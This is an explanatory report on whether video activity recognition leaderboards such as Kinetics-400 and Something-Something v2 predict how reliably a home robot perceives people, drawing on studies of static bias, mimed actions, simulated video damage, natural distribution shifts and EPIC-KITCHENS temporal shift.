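# Do activity recognition leaderboards predict how reliably a robot perceives people at home?

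## What activity recognition leaderboards measure and what a home robot needs

Activity recognition is the task of assigning a label such as "drinking" or "lying down" to a recording of a person. The recording may come from a camera, from motion sensors in a watch or phone, or from both. To compare methods, each research team trains a model on the same public dataset, tests it on the same held-out recordings and publishes a score. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on one fixed test set, using one metric.

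Home robots are one intended use of activity recognition. In *Human activity recognition at home*, Shahabian Alashti, Bamorovat Abadi and colleagues expect robots to help people with housework or serve them food, and note that many such tasks require a perception system that can detect what people are doing. Much of the time, no operator or technician would be watching the robot. A developer choosing a recognition model for it will probably look at a leaderboard, since little else compares so many models side by side. Whether the top model will also make the fewest mistakes in somebody's kitchen depends on how the score was produced and how much the kitchen differs from the test set.

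### How a leaderboard entry comes about

Dataset builders cut video recordings into clips of a few seconds, each showing one action, and give each clip exactly one label from a closed list. They then divide the clips into a training set, from which models learn, a validation set, on which teams tune their settings, and a test set. For each held-out clip, a model scores every label on the list, and the clip counts as correct if the highest-scoring label matches the annotators' label. The share of correct clips is the top-1 accuracy, the usual metric for ranking video models. Papers often also report top-5 accuracy, which only requires the right label to be among the five highest-scoring ones, but this is not much use for a robot that has to choose a single action.

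Within this procedure, teams can choose how much video data their models process. Lu, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Video Transformers for Action Understanding with VLM-aided Training*, list the settings behind 23 results on Kinetics-400, a large set of YouTube clips. The models took in between 8 and 96 frames at a time and processed between 6 and 64 differently cropped versions of each clip. Lu and colleagues' own model scored 93.4% with 32 frames and 94.3% with 64 larger frames. A robot that has to respond within a second may not have time to process 64 crops.

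The metrics are easiest to see on a small example. Suppose a test set has 200 clips and three labels, and a model produces these results:

| What the clip shows | Output "walking" | Output "drinking" | Output "lying down" | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 95 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| Drinking | 6 | 72 | 2 | 80 |
| Lying down | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |

The correct clips lie on the diagonal. There are 95 + 72 + 12 = 179 of them out of 200, so top-1 accuracy is 89.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct clips for each activity (95%, 90% and 60%), which gives 81.7%. This way, a rare activity counts as much as a common one.

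Evaluating a robot that should check on people who are lying down requires other figures. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model detects, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag, here 177 of 180, or 98.3%. A model with high specificity can still raise many false alarms if the event is rare. Precision is the share of detections that are right, here 12 of 15, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60), or about 0.69.

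Another model could label all 100 walking clips and 79 of the 80 drinking clips correctly but never output "lying down". It would also have 179 correct clips, so a leaderboard sorted by top-1 accuracy would show a tie, although this model's balanced accuracy would be only 66% and its sensitivity to lying down would be zero.

Top-1 accuracy also does not account for the model's confidence. *VideoSEMA* (2026), which introduces a video model of the same name, includes an example in which a video of a person ripping paper is played backwards. VideoSEMA output the right label with low confidence, while another model, VideoMamba, output a wrong label with moderate confidence. The first is scored as correct and the second as incorrect, but a robot that acts only above some level of confidence might have ignored the right label and acted on the wrong one.

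### Kinetics-400 and Something-Something v2

Kinetics-400 (K400) covers 400 human actions in YouTube clips, each trimmed to a single action of around 10 seconds. *VideoSEMA* reports a split of about 240,000 training, 20,000 validation and 40,000 test clips. The classes include people handling objects and interacting with each other, in many settings and from many viewpoints. *UniFormerV2* (2023), which claimed the first top-1 accuracy of 90% on K400, describes the dataset as "scene-related", meaning that the surroundings carry much of the information about the label. Because people chose to film and upload these moments, the action is usually in the picture.

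Something-Something v2 (SSv2) contains 2- to 6-second clips of people doing simple things with everyday objects. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) reports 220,847 videos in 174 classes, split into 168,913 for training, 24,777 for validation and 27,157 for testing, and notes that motion matters more in this dataset than the scene's appearance. This is because a single frame is often not enough to tell similar labels apart. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) lists examples such as "Pushing something from left to right" and its mirror image, and "Throwing something" and "Pretending to throw something". However, the labels don't name the object, which can be what matters in a home. "Turning something upside down" applies to both an empty cup on a draining rack and a full pan over the floor.

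### The best scores in late 2026

Papers with Code was a standard place to look up best scores. It listed results by task, dataset and metric, and had about 1,500 leaderboards, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Meta closed it in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), the address now redirects to a Hugging Face page of trending papers and the leaderboards are gone, though a frozen archive of the data survives. CodeSOTA offers a competing service, but Coursera gives the same closing date and also reports that the data survives. Niels, of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote on Hacker News that he was working on a revival in which AI agents read the papers and generate the leaderboards, while he verifies the results himself for now.

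Several third-party trackers have filled the gap, and two of them, HyperAI's *Action Classification On Kinetics 400* and Wizwand's *Action Recognition*, list 93.6% as the best top-1 accuracy on K400. That score belongs to the model in *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2024), which is designed to take in about twelve kinds of data, from video to X-rays. The model of Lu and colleagues is second on HyperAI's list at 93.4%, their result with the smaller frames. The same table in their paper also reports 94.3%, which would put the model first, and their abstract gives 93.8%. The 0.2-point gap between the top two on HyperAI's list amounts to 40 of the 20,000 validation clips and is smaller than the margin of sampling error on either score, about 0.3 points, so their order means very little.

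The best score on SSv2 is even harder to establish. Wizwand lists 79.8% as the top validation score, again from Lu and colleagues, whose tables agree but whose abstract gives 83.4%. Another Wizwand page credits OmniVec2 with 86.1%, more than six points above 79.8%, but an automatically compiled list is weak evidence for so large a jump. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports 84.5 on a multiple-choice version of SSv2, where the model picks from a few options instead of 174 classes, so that score isn't comparable with the others. About 80% is the safest reading, and the 86.1% figure is unconfirmed.

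Judged by leaderboard scores, progress has been slow. *InternVideo* (2022) reached 91.1% on K400 and 77.2% on SSv2, and the best results have since risen by about two and a half points on each.

### What each kind of split can show

A score also depends on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. In a random split, they shuffle all the clips and set some aside for testing, so the same people and rooms, and even neighbouring seconds of one recording, can appear in both sets. *Beyond Confusion* (Geissler, Nshimyimana and colleagues, 2024), which examined six datasets from body-worn motion sensors, warns that shuffling short windows of data overestimates performance. People repeat their movements from one moment to the next, so a test window may have a near-copy in the training set. High accuracy on a random split shows that a model can label data similar to its training data.

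A cross-subject split tests the model on people who were not in its training data. The result is more reliable when the test includes more people. PAMAP2, one of the six datasets, has 18 activities but only nine participants, and a result on one or two of them could be luck. Geissler and colleagues therefore recommend cross-validation, in which different people or recording sessions take turns as the test set.

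In a cross-view split, the test clips come from camera positions that are absent from training. This can be a much easier test than a cross-subject split, which tests on new people. On NTU RGB+D 60, a dataset of 60 actions recorded with depth cameras, Wizwand lists one model, RGBPose-Conv3D, at 99.6% on the cross-view split and 97% on the cross-subject split. Its error rate is more than seven times as high for new people as for new camera positions. When several cameras film a performance at once, a cross-view test can include performances that also appear in the training data from another angle.

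A chronological split uses earlier recordings for training and later ones for testing. It comes closest to the situation of a robot already working in a home, because the robot always operates after its training data was recorded. Such a split can show whether accuracy holds up as habits, furniture and daylight change. If all the recordings come from one home, the results give no evidence about accuracy in other homes.

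All four kinds of split usually divide a single dataset, so the test is in-domain, meaning that the held-out data come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-domain test uses data from another source. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) observe that most action recognition research involves little or no distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later given. They expect such shifts in most real applications because of changes in background, lighting, camera model, the size of objects in the picture and patterns of motion.

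### One perception step in a kitchen

Suppose a robot about as tall as a kitchen worktop has to offer help when somebody needs it and otherwise keep out of the way. It rolls into the kitchen while a woman is putting away her shopping.

A home robot's video isn't cut into clips, so the robot has to choose a window itself, perhaps the last four seconds, and choose again a second later. Some windows will contain the end of one activity and the start of the next. Geissler and colleagues found such transitions among the stretches of sensor data that none of their six methods could label correctly, along with ambiguous labels and moments when a participant fidgeted during a "static" activity. Trimming a K400 clip to a single action removes most of this difficulty. A robot that produces one label per second over a sixteen-hour day also produces 57,600 labels, nearly three times the number of clips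 in the K400 validation set. At the 6.4% error rate of the leading K400 model, about 3,700 of them would be wrong. Software can smooth over many isolated errors, but it can do little about a mistake that lasts as long as the activity.

The robot also has a poor view. From its height, the worktop hides the woman's hands, and when she crouches at the fridge, the open door hides nearly all of her. Because the robot is moving, the whole picture shifts even while she stands still. SSv2 has a class for camera movement, "Moving away from something with your camera", but there the movement is the action to recognise, whereas the robot has to recognise every activity despite its own movement.

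Then she sits down on the floor to sort out a low drawer. If the label list has no entry for this, a standard classifier still outputs its highest-scoring label, perhaps "lying down". This weakness doesn't lower its leaderboard score, because every test clip has its correct label on the list.

The robot now has to come closer, speak, call somebody or stay where it is. Top-1 accuracy counts every error equally. Confusing eating with drinking will seldom matter here, but mistaking an injured person for a resting one could be very serious. The robot might also abstain, giving no answer or taking no action when it is unsure. That could be the best choice in this kitchen, but top-1 scoring counts a missing answer as wrong.

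Finally, nobody steps in to correct a home robot's mistakes. Schiappa and colleagues describe a football match in which an AI ball tracker, used in place of human camera operators, repeatedly mistook a linesman's bald head for the ball. An operator would have swung the camera back after a second or two. In a test set, an error affects only one clip, but a robot that misreads a scene may drive somewhere else, so the mistake changes what it sees next.

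### What would count as predictive validity

Despite these differences, leaderboard scores may still be useful for choosing a robot's perception model. A model that does better on YouTube clips may also do better in kitchens, for the same underlying reasons. The scores' usefulness depends on their predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts the outcome people use it to forecast, which here is reliability in a home.

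Direct evidence would need leaderboard scores and home results for the same models. A researcher could take a dozen models from different parts of a leaderboard, run each on the same robot in the same homes, and log missed events and false alarms. If the higher-scoring models made fewer mistakes at home, the leaderboard would be of some use for predicting how models rank there. That would be enough for a developer who only wants the best model available. But whether the robot can safely run unsupervised depends on how often it makes mistakes, and a leaderboard could rank all dozen models correctly even if they all fail too often. A trial of one model can show how far performance drops between the test set and the home, but not whether a different model would have dropped less.

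Such a comparison would take a long time. If the event of interest happens once a day and a model detects 27 out of 30 in a month, its measured sensitivity is 90%, plus or minus roughly 11 points. The two leading K400 models on HyperAI's list are 0.2 points apart. A trial in a few homes might distinguish a good model from a bad one, but not models ranked next to each other at the top of a leaderboard.

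RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for domestic service robots, could provide evidence of this kind because teams bring real robots and work under one rulebook. But Shahabian Alashti and colleagues reviewed the rulebooks from 2009 to 2020 and found little activity recognition in them. More than half of the tasks that involved it only required the robot to notice a person waving as a signal to continue. The exception was a 2014 technical challenge in which robots had to recognise what people were doing, with categories that included standing, sitting and lying. A later challenge asked robots to learn actions on the fly, but no team attempted it in 2017 or 2018. Shahabian Alashti and colleagues proposed a dedicated task in which a robot would combine its own sensors with wearables and sensors in the house to recognise postures and activities in different rooms.

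## Recognising actions with the people removed: the Kinetics masking test and Mimetics

Even without home trials of ranked models, researchers can remove one source of information from a test set's clips and measure how much of the score remains. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) greyed out everyone their software could find in K400 and trained a network on what was left. The network still labelled 65.7% of ordinary clips correctly.

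The experiment dates from a time when the best models scored about 77% on K400, against more than 93% today, but it demonstrated that a network can earn a high score without recognising the action. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) defines static bias as excessive reliance on cues such as the background or objects instead of human movement. K400 is known for background bias. Motion matters more in SSv2, but according to *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025), models still tend to rely on the objects that appear often in that dataset.

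### The masking experiment

Weinzaepfel and Rogez ran a pose detector on every frame, linked the detections of each person over time, and painted the resulting boxes grey. They also made the opposite version, in which everything outside the boxes was grey. They then trained a 3D convolutional network on each version of the dataset. Such a network applies its filters across several frames at once, so it can in principle pick up movement. Finally, they tested each trained network on all three versions of the validation clips, with these top-1 accuracies:

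| Training clips | Tested on original clips | Tested with people greyed out | Tested with background greyed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% | 45.7% |
| People greyed out | 65.7% | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Background greyed out | 65.8% | 45.7% | 65.3% |

The ordinary network in the first row scores 74.5% on ordinary clips and 38.7% when the people are masked. Random guessing among 400 labels would score 0.25%, so the network had learned a great deal about scenes and objects. The 38.7% may understate how much it had learned about them, because the training clips had no grey boxes, and the unfamiliar boxes may have lowered the score.

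Training on masked clips removes that difficulty, and accuracy on masked clips rises to 63.9%. So for nearly two thirds of the clips, what surrounds the person is enough to pick the right label out of 400. This is better evidence about the dataset than about the ordinary network. On original clips, the network trained on masked clips scores 65.7%, only 8.8 points below the 74.5% of the ordinary network, which was trained with people visible. The ordinary network doesn't necessarily get 65.7 of its points from context, but nobody could tell from a leaderboard if it did.

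In the third row, a network trained only on the contents of the boxes does about as well, at 65.3%, but a box around a person also contains whatever is near the person. Weinzaepfel and Rogez give the example of a slalom skier, whose box is full of snow, and objects in use are usually inside the box too. The network trained with people greyed out scores 41.8% on clips that show only the boxes, although it had little chance to learn what human movement looks like. The network trained only on boxes scores 45.7% on clips without people, higher than the ordinary network. Both must be getting much of their accuracy from scenery and objects, so the 65.3% cannot count as a score for recognising bodies.

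The masking also errs in the opposite direction, by leaving in some information about the people. The detector often missed people in K400's many close-ups of faces and clips filmed from the actor's own viewpoint, so some "masked" clips still show hands at work. The grey box also moves with the person inside it, which could help a model recognise an action such as a long jump. The 65.7% is probably a somewhat high estimate of how well a model can recognise actions from surroundings alone.

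Removing people from the training clips raised accuracy on the original clips for some classes. Accuracy rose from 62% to 72% for "long jump" and from 59.2% to 65.3% for "peeling potatoes". Each class has only about 50 validation clips, so a ten-point gain is about five clips, and the biggest gains among 400 classes are partly due to chance. Still, it's odd that hiding the action during training would improve action recognition for any class.

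### Mimed actions

Weinzaepfel and Rogez also tried the reverse, keeping the person and removing the context. Their Mimetics dataset has 713 YouTube clips of people miming actions from 50 K400 classes. Some are mime artists, others are playing party games, and one group of footballers pretends to bowl on a football pitch. The researchers kept only clips in which a human observer could recognise the action, and used them only to test models trained on ordinary K400 clips.

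| Model | Input | K400 | Mimetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional network | Colour video | 74.5% | 8.6% |
| SIP-Net | Internal features of a pose detector | 32.8% | 14.2% |
| STGCN with OpenPose | 2D positions of body joints | 30.7% | 12.6% |
| STGCN3D | Estimated 3D positions of body joints | 10.6% | 5.8% |

The video network beats SIP-Net by more than 40 points on K400 but scores lower on Mimetics, so anyone using K400 scores to choose between them for out-of-context actions would have picked the worse model. A version of the video network that takes in optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves but not its colours, scored 11.8% on Mimetics. A video model pretrained on 65 million social-media videos reached 11.3%, so more training data did not close the gap.

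Weinzaepfel and Rogez also marked whether each clip contained a relevant object or scene. On the 584 clips with neither, the video network scored 4.5% and SIP-Net 12.7%. Combined with the totals for all 713 clips, this implies that the video network got about 26% right on the 129 clips that did contain a relevant object or scene. The size of the missing object also mattered. For actions with large objects, such as archery or playing the guitar, the video network scored 6.7% and SIP-Net 17.5%. For actions with a small object or none, the video network did better, scoring 11.2% to SIP-Net's 9.0%. A toothbrush, for example, is barely visible in most training clips, so a network has to learn from the hand and face.

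Static bias explains only part of the collapse. Mimes exaggerate, and on the 203 clips with mime artists, the video, flow and SIP-Net models all scored below 7%. K400 also has separate labels for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained SIP-Net on only the 50 relevant classes, its score rose from 14.2% to 25.1%.

Pose models scored much higher in *Quo Vadis, Skeleton Action Recognition?* (Gupta, Thatipelli and colleagues, 2020), whose Skeleton-Mimetics dataset reduces 319 out-of-context performances to moving 3D skeletons. The best model scored 57.4%, but this can't be compared directly with SIP-Net's 14.2% because the test was much easier. Gupta and colleagues selected 23 classes with exaggerated movements, and the model chose only among those 23. Results by class ranged from 93% for golf driving to 16% for playing tennis.

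A robot developer who switched to skeletons to avoid static bias would face other problems. Gupta and colleagues left K400-style classes out of their training data if the body is often hidden, the person hardly moves, or the object defines the action, as in peeling potatoes. Much of what people do at home fits one of these descriptions. SIP-Net scored zero on "eating chips" in K400.

### A person on the kitchen floor

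Suppose a man is lying on his kitchen floor, with a pan on the hob and a chopping board on the worktop. A cupboard hides his upper body from the robot, but the cooker and pan are in full view. In the training videos, people in rooms like this were nearly always cooking, so a model with strong static bias could output "cooking" with high confidence. The robot would then never reach the separate problem of telling whether he fell or lay down deliberately. A milder error could occur when a woman eats soup in bed. If the model outputs "sleeping" or "reading" because of the pillows and bedside lamp, a robot that tracks meals would record that she skipped lunch.

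*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested this kind of conflict with HAT Action Swap, a dataset that pastes a person from one K400 clip onto a background from another class. One of the models tested was CLIP, which matches single images to text. On backgrounds from "cleaning toilet", CLIP predicted "cleaning toilet" for 68% of the clips and never predicted the person's real action. On backgrounds from "washing feet", which could be almost anywhere, it never predicted "washing feet". The bias is strongest where a room looks distinctive and usually goes with one activity, which is broadly true of bathrooms and kitchens. The scene's influence also varies by action. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) rendered synthetic people in three outdoor scenes and found that accuracy depended on the scene for golf and celebrating, but hardly at all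 for jogging and cartwheels.

*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that take video as input, using clips from Charades, a dataset of everyday household activities. The questions were about actions that were absent from the clip but common in that kind of room or with an object in view. For one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell from 66% to 49% as the room made the absent action more likely. With objects it fell from 57% to 23%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. So an object in view may mislead a robot more than the room does.

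Among the actions that most often accompany an object, however, the model correctly rejected those specific to that object 67% of the time, so it was not simply matching objects to their typical uses. Its accuracy was only 22% and 30% in the two less specific groups, which contain actions that people do with almost anything, such as picking up and putting down. A home robot with this weakness might wrongly report that somebody has picked up the pill bottle more often than it wrongly reports "cooking".

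### When context is legitimate evidence

A good model should not ignore the surroundings. People use them to recognise actions, and a pan on a lit hob is evidence that someone is cooking. Zhou and colleagues cut people out along their outlines, which avoids the leftover scenery in Weinzaepfel and Rogez's boxes, and trained a classifier on the cut-outs alone. Its accuracy on 50 ordinary K400 classes was 23.5%, against 49.9% for the same design trained on full video. It labelled more of the swapped clips correctly, 23.3% instead of 9.6%, but few developers would accept that gain in exchange for the loss on the ordinary classes.

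Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, distinguish signals, which are cues essential to a label, from biases, which only tend to occur with it. They can be told apart by changing the cue and checking whether the correct label changes. A frog moved from a swamp to a desert is still a frog, so the swamp is a bias. By this test, the water around a swimmer is a signal, because the same movements on a carpet are not swimming. The kitchen around a man lying down is a bias. Bahng and colleagues also point out that randomly splitting one source of data cannot expose a model's reliance on a bias, because the cue occurs with the same labels in both halves.

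Even a bias can be worth using if it goes with the same activities in the home as in the training data. As an invented example, suppose that cooking is 500 times as common in this kitchen as lying on the floor, and that the robot is 20 times as likely to get this poor view of the man's legs if he is lying down as if he is cooking. Cooking is still 25 times as likely (500 ÷ 20), so "cooking" is the best single answer. A robot that always gives the best single answer will be right about 96% of the time when it has a view like this, but it will miss every person on the floor whom it sees this badly.

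Relying on context is therefore defensible for ordinary activities, where the usual associations apply and a mistake does little harm. It is least defensible for rare events, which are often the reason for having the robot. Even then, the robot need not discard the context. In the example, the remaining 4% chance that the man is on the floor is ample reason to drive around the cupboard and look again, but a top-1 label omits that probability.

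### Has the weakness shrunk?

It has shrunk a little, on the evidence of Zhou and colleagues. They gave several models the swapped clips with five possible answers, including the person's real action and the action that belonged to the background:

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action | Correct on Mimetics, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
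| InternVL3-8B (video language model) | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B (video language model) | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

The largest model did best, but it still chose the background slightly more often than the person. Increasing the model's size from 8 to 78 billion parameters helped it recognise the person's action but barely reduced the background errors. Using more frames improved recognition and reduced background errors. Telling GPT-4o mini to ignore where the video takes place and judge by the movements also cut its background errors from about 51% to 42%. The clips are artificial composites, and Zhou and colleagues caution that they tested only a handful of models.

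Most of the apparent progress in the Mimetics column, from 8.6% in 2019 to 66.6%, comes from the shorter list of answers. Slow-Only, an older, conventional classifier, scores 57.6% with five choices and 6.3% with all 400 labels.

Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, built a more controlled successor to Mimetics. They recorded 86 mimed actions with motion capture, animated them, and placed each performance on different backgrounds. Choosing from four answers, six vision-language models scored between 29% and 52% on a blank background. A matching background, such as a basketball court for a mimed shot, raised the range to 57–73%, and a misleading one lowered it to 22–37%. People scored at least 98% in every condition. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the models' errors, since the clips are animated and three worked examples raised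 GPT-4o mini's score from 42% to 74%. The models were also small or already dated, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest on a blank background.

Newer models did no better when Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, reduced a moving body to dots at its joints. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and others scored roughly 34–41% with three choices, where guessing gives 33%, while people scored 93%. This is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because only two people rated the clips and the models received eight small consecutive frames, which cover well under a second at normal video speed.

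The test closest to a home robot's situation is in *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026). The paper collects clips in which the setting suggests an action that never happens, such as a person next to a piano who isn't playing it. The models had to choose among eleven answers, one of them "None". Most of the 20 models scored above 90% when the action took place. When it didn't, most scored between 20% and 35%, and the best scored only 51.5%. People scored 86.6% on the easier task of judging whether one named action was absent. Models that write out their reasoning before answering mostly did worse. Removing the most tempting wrong answer raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that the errors come more from favouring a plausible label than from an inability to see what is happening. Nearly all the models were open, and most had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the largest models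 of 2026 might do better.

For someone reading a leaderboard, the most useful comparison is between Valley-Eagle-7B and VideoLLaMA3-7B. They scored 96.4% and 96.0% on clips where the action took place, but 11.1% and 51.5% on clips where it was missing.

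## The same actions under different filming conditions: Kinetics400-P, UCF101-DS and EPIC-KITCHENS

Accuracy can also fall when only the recording gets worse and the person, action and room stay the same. Schiappa and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) damaged the test clips of four datasets in controlled ways and ran six models on them. Four of the models (R3D, I3D, SlowFast and X3D) are convolutional networks. The other two, TimeSformer and MViT, are transformers, which can relate any part of a clip directly to any other. The six models scored roughly 72% to 79% on undamaged K400 clips, far below today's best, so the exact losses are out of date, but the study is still useful because it separates the effects of different kinds of damage.

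### Eighteen kinds of damage and two scores

Schiappa and colleagues used 18 types of perturbation: four kinds of noise, three of blur, three of compression, three of camera motion, and five changes to the timing or order of the frames. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 90 perturbations in total. They applied all 90 to every test clip, so the K400 version, Kinetics400-P, contains 1.6 million clips. They did the same with SSv2 and two smaller sets of short clips, UCF101 and HMDB51.

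They measured the losses with two scores. If A is a model's accuracy in per cent on clean clips and B its accuracy on perturbed clips, then:

- absolute robustness = 1 − (A − B) / 100
- relative robustness = 1 − (A − B) / A, which is the same as B / A

On K400 clips with Gaussian noise, for example, R3D has an absolute score of 0.61 and a relative score of 0.47. The absolute score means that its accuracy fell by 39 percentage points, and the relative score means that this drop was 53% of its accuracy on clean clips. Its clean accuracy was therefore about 74% (39 ÷ 0.53), and its accuracy with noise was about 35%.

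The absolute score can be misleading, because a model that is less accurate on clean video has less accuracy to lose. On UCF101 clips with defocus blur, R3D scores 0.63 when trained from scratch and 0.53 when pretrained on K400, which makes the pretrained version look worse. But its relative score is higher, at 0.43 against 0.37. By the same calculation as before, accuracy fell from about 59% to 22% for the version trained from scratch and from about 83% to 36% for the pretrained version, so the pretrained version is the better choice for blurred video.

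### What each kind of damage cost

This table gives the percentage points that each model lost on K400, averaged over the five levels of severity:

| Perturbation | R3D | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer | MViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 29 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 13 | 7 |
| Blur | 22 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Camera motion | 11 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Compression | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
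| Frame timing and order | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The transformers withstood noise much better than the convolutional networks, but their advantage under blur was small. Model size doesn't explain the difference. MViT has less than a third of TimeSformer's parameters and did about as well, and X3D, with about a ninth of R3D's parameters, lost roughly as much as R3D.

Noise did more harm on SSv2, where SlowFast dropped 49 points. With heavy noise, SlowFast labelled a large share of the clips "Showing something next to something", regardless of what they showed. A robot in a dim room could similarly repeat one wrong label for as long as the light stays poor.

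### Why reversing a clip hardly matters on Kinetics

Playing a K400 clip backwards cost I3D 3 points. On SSv2, it cost the same kind of network 48.

The main reason is that reversing an SSv2 clip can change its correct label. If somebody pushes a cup from left to right, the reversed clip shows the cup moving from right to left, which has its own label. A model that correctly perceives the new direction will output that label, and the benchmark will count it as an error. The 48-point loss is therefore partly a sign that I3D follows movement on SSv2. On K400, archery played backwards is still archery, and nearly every frame shows a bow, so a model can find the label without knowing which frame came first. I3D's small loss on K400, like the results of the masking test, suggests that it hardly needs to follow movement on that dataset.

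*Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) found a similar contrast on smaller versions of the two datasets. Kinetics models lost little accuracy when transmission errors corrupted the video, even when people could no longer recognise some of the frames, while SSv2 models were more sensitive. Newer models may also make little use of motion. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, TemRobBench, in which large multimodal models often ignored it.

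Quite a few household activities differ mainly in the order of their frames. Sitting down and standing up can consist of almost the same frames in opposite order, and so can taking a pill box out of a cupboard and putting it back. A high score on K400 for robustness to changes in frame order therefore shouldn't reassure a robot developer, since it might mean that the model ignores order and would confuse these activities.

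### Which perturbations resemble a robot's camera

Motion blur is probably the closest match, especially when a robot turns in a poorly lit room and its camera needs a long exposure. It lowered the K400 models' scores by 14 to 27 points. Gaussian noise, which Schiappa and colleagues associate with low light, lowered the convolutional networks' scores by 39 to 48 points, TimeSformer's by 20 and MViT's by 10. Zoom blur could occur when a robot drives quickly towards something. Compression and frozen frames matter mainly if the robot sends its video to another computer for processing.

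The "camera motion" perturbations resemble the motion of a robot's camera less than their name suggests. Translation cuts a 224-pixel square from a random place in each 256-pixel frame, so the picture jitters by 32 pixels at most. Another perturbation tilts the whole clip by a fixed angle, which seldom happens to a wheeled robot on a level floor. The third rotates every frame by a different random angle. On K400, this reduced accuracy less than the fixed tilt did, and Schiappa and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because some frames come out nearly upright. On SSv2, SlowFast kept only 10% of its accuracy on clean video, possibly because the network processed the rotation as movement in the scene.

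None of the three datasets reproduces the view from a robot driving past a table. Nearby objects sweep across the picture faster than the far wall, and the table may hide the person for a second or two. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks for mostly taking distortions designed for photographs and applying them frame by frame. According to *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026), most benchmarks for video language models still assume stable lighting, an unobstructed view and smooth camera movement.

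Researchers are adding harder tests. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* tests four video models of equal size on occlusion (where part of the picture is missing), corruption and frame order. *VCR-Bench* (2026) presents a modular, open-source benchmark for the robustness of video classifiers.

### UCF101-DS: differences that somebody filmed

Simulated damage is easy to produce, but it may not predict how models perform on video that differs naturally. Schiappa and colleagues built UCF101-DS to test this. They searched YouTube for 47 actions from UCF101 together with terms such as "at night", "in rain" and "old person", checked the results by hand, and cut 536 videos into 4,708 clips. The dataset's 63 distribution shifts come from the search terms.

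Few of the clips look like they were filmed in a home. There are 992 with an unusual point of view, 777 outdoors and 616 with unusual lighting, but only 96 indoors. The search terms for the indoor clips include "at the gym" and "in court" as well as "at home". Another 59 clips have an obstructed view, and 47 cover age, with children and old people together. In another 420, animals, toys or people in costume replace the usual actors.

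Schiappa and colleagues tested MViT and ResNet50, a convolutional network, and concluded that neither is typically robust to natural shifts. They plot the accuracies without stating an overall loss, but give counts for two long videos. In one, of a haircut, MViT labelled 32 of 76 clips correctly and ResNet50 labelled 18. In the other, of a high jump, MViT labelled 14 of 31 correctly, ResNet50 nine, and X3D and R3D two each. Two videos can't represent the whole dataset, but they show that a model's output can keep changing between right and wrong while the activity stays the same. A robot using such a model would detect a person repeatedly starting and stopping.

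MViT handled occlusion, changes of scene and differences in ethnicity better, while ResNet50 handled changes in playback speed and age better. The result for age is relevant to robots for older people, but 47 clips are far too few to confirm it.

Training on the simulated perturbations helped ResNet50 on UCF101-DS and hurt MViT, which reversed their ranking. Adding noise and rotation to a transformer's training clips could therefore make it less reliable in real homes. The effect may depend on how the developer chooses the perturbations. *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust* (2024) describes a method that searches for the perturbations that are hardest for a model and gradually increases their strength. It outperformed other training methods under realistic shifts for three models, including the transformer Video Swin.

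### EPIC-KITCHENS-100: the same people two years later

In *Rescaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of a two-year gap between training and test footage. They used EPIC-KITCHENS-100, which has 100 hours of unscripted cooking and cleaning in 45 kitchens, filmed by participants wearing head-mounted cameras. Each of the 89,977 short actions in the dataset is labelled with a verb and a noun, such as "wash" and "pan", and a model has to get both right.

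About half of the footage dates from 2018. Two years later, 16 of the original 32 participants recorded more, and half of these 16 had moved home in the meantime. For the dataset's adaptation challenge, a model learns from the 2018 recordings of these 16 people, with labels, and may also use some of their 2020 recordings without labels. The test consists of other recordings from 2020. Damen and colleagues give these accuracies for a baseline that combines colour video, optical flow and sound:

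| Training data | Verb | Noun | Whole action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, labelled | 44.4% | 25.3% | 16.8% |
| 2018, labelled, and 2020, unlabelled | 46.9% | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| 2020, labelled | 59.1% | 40.3% | 30.4% |
| Both years, labelled | 59.4% | 41.9% | 31.3% |

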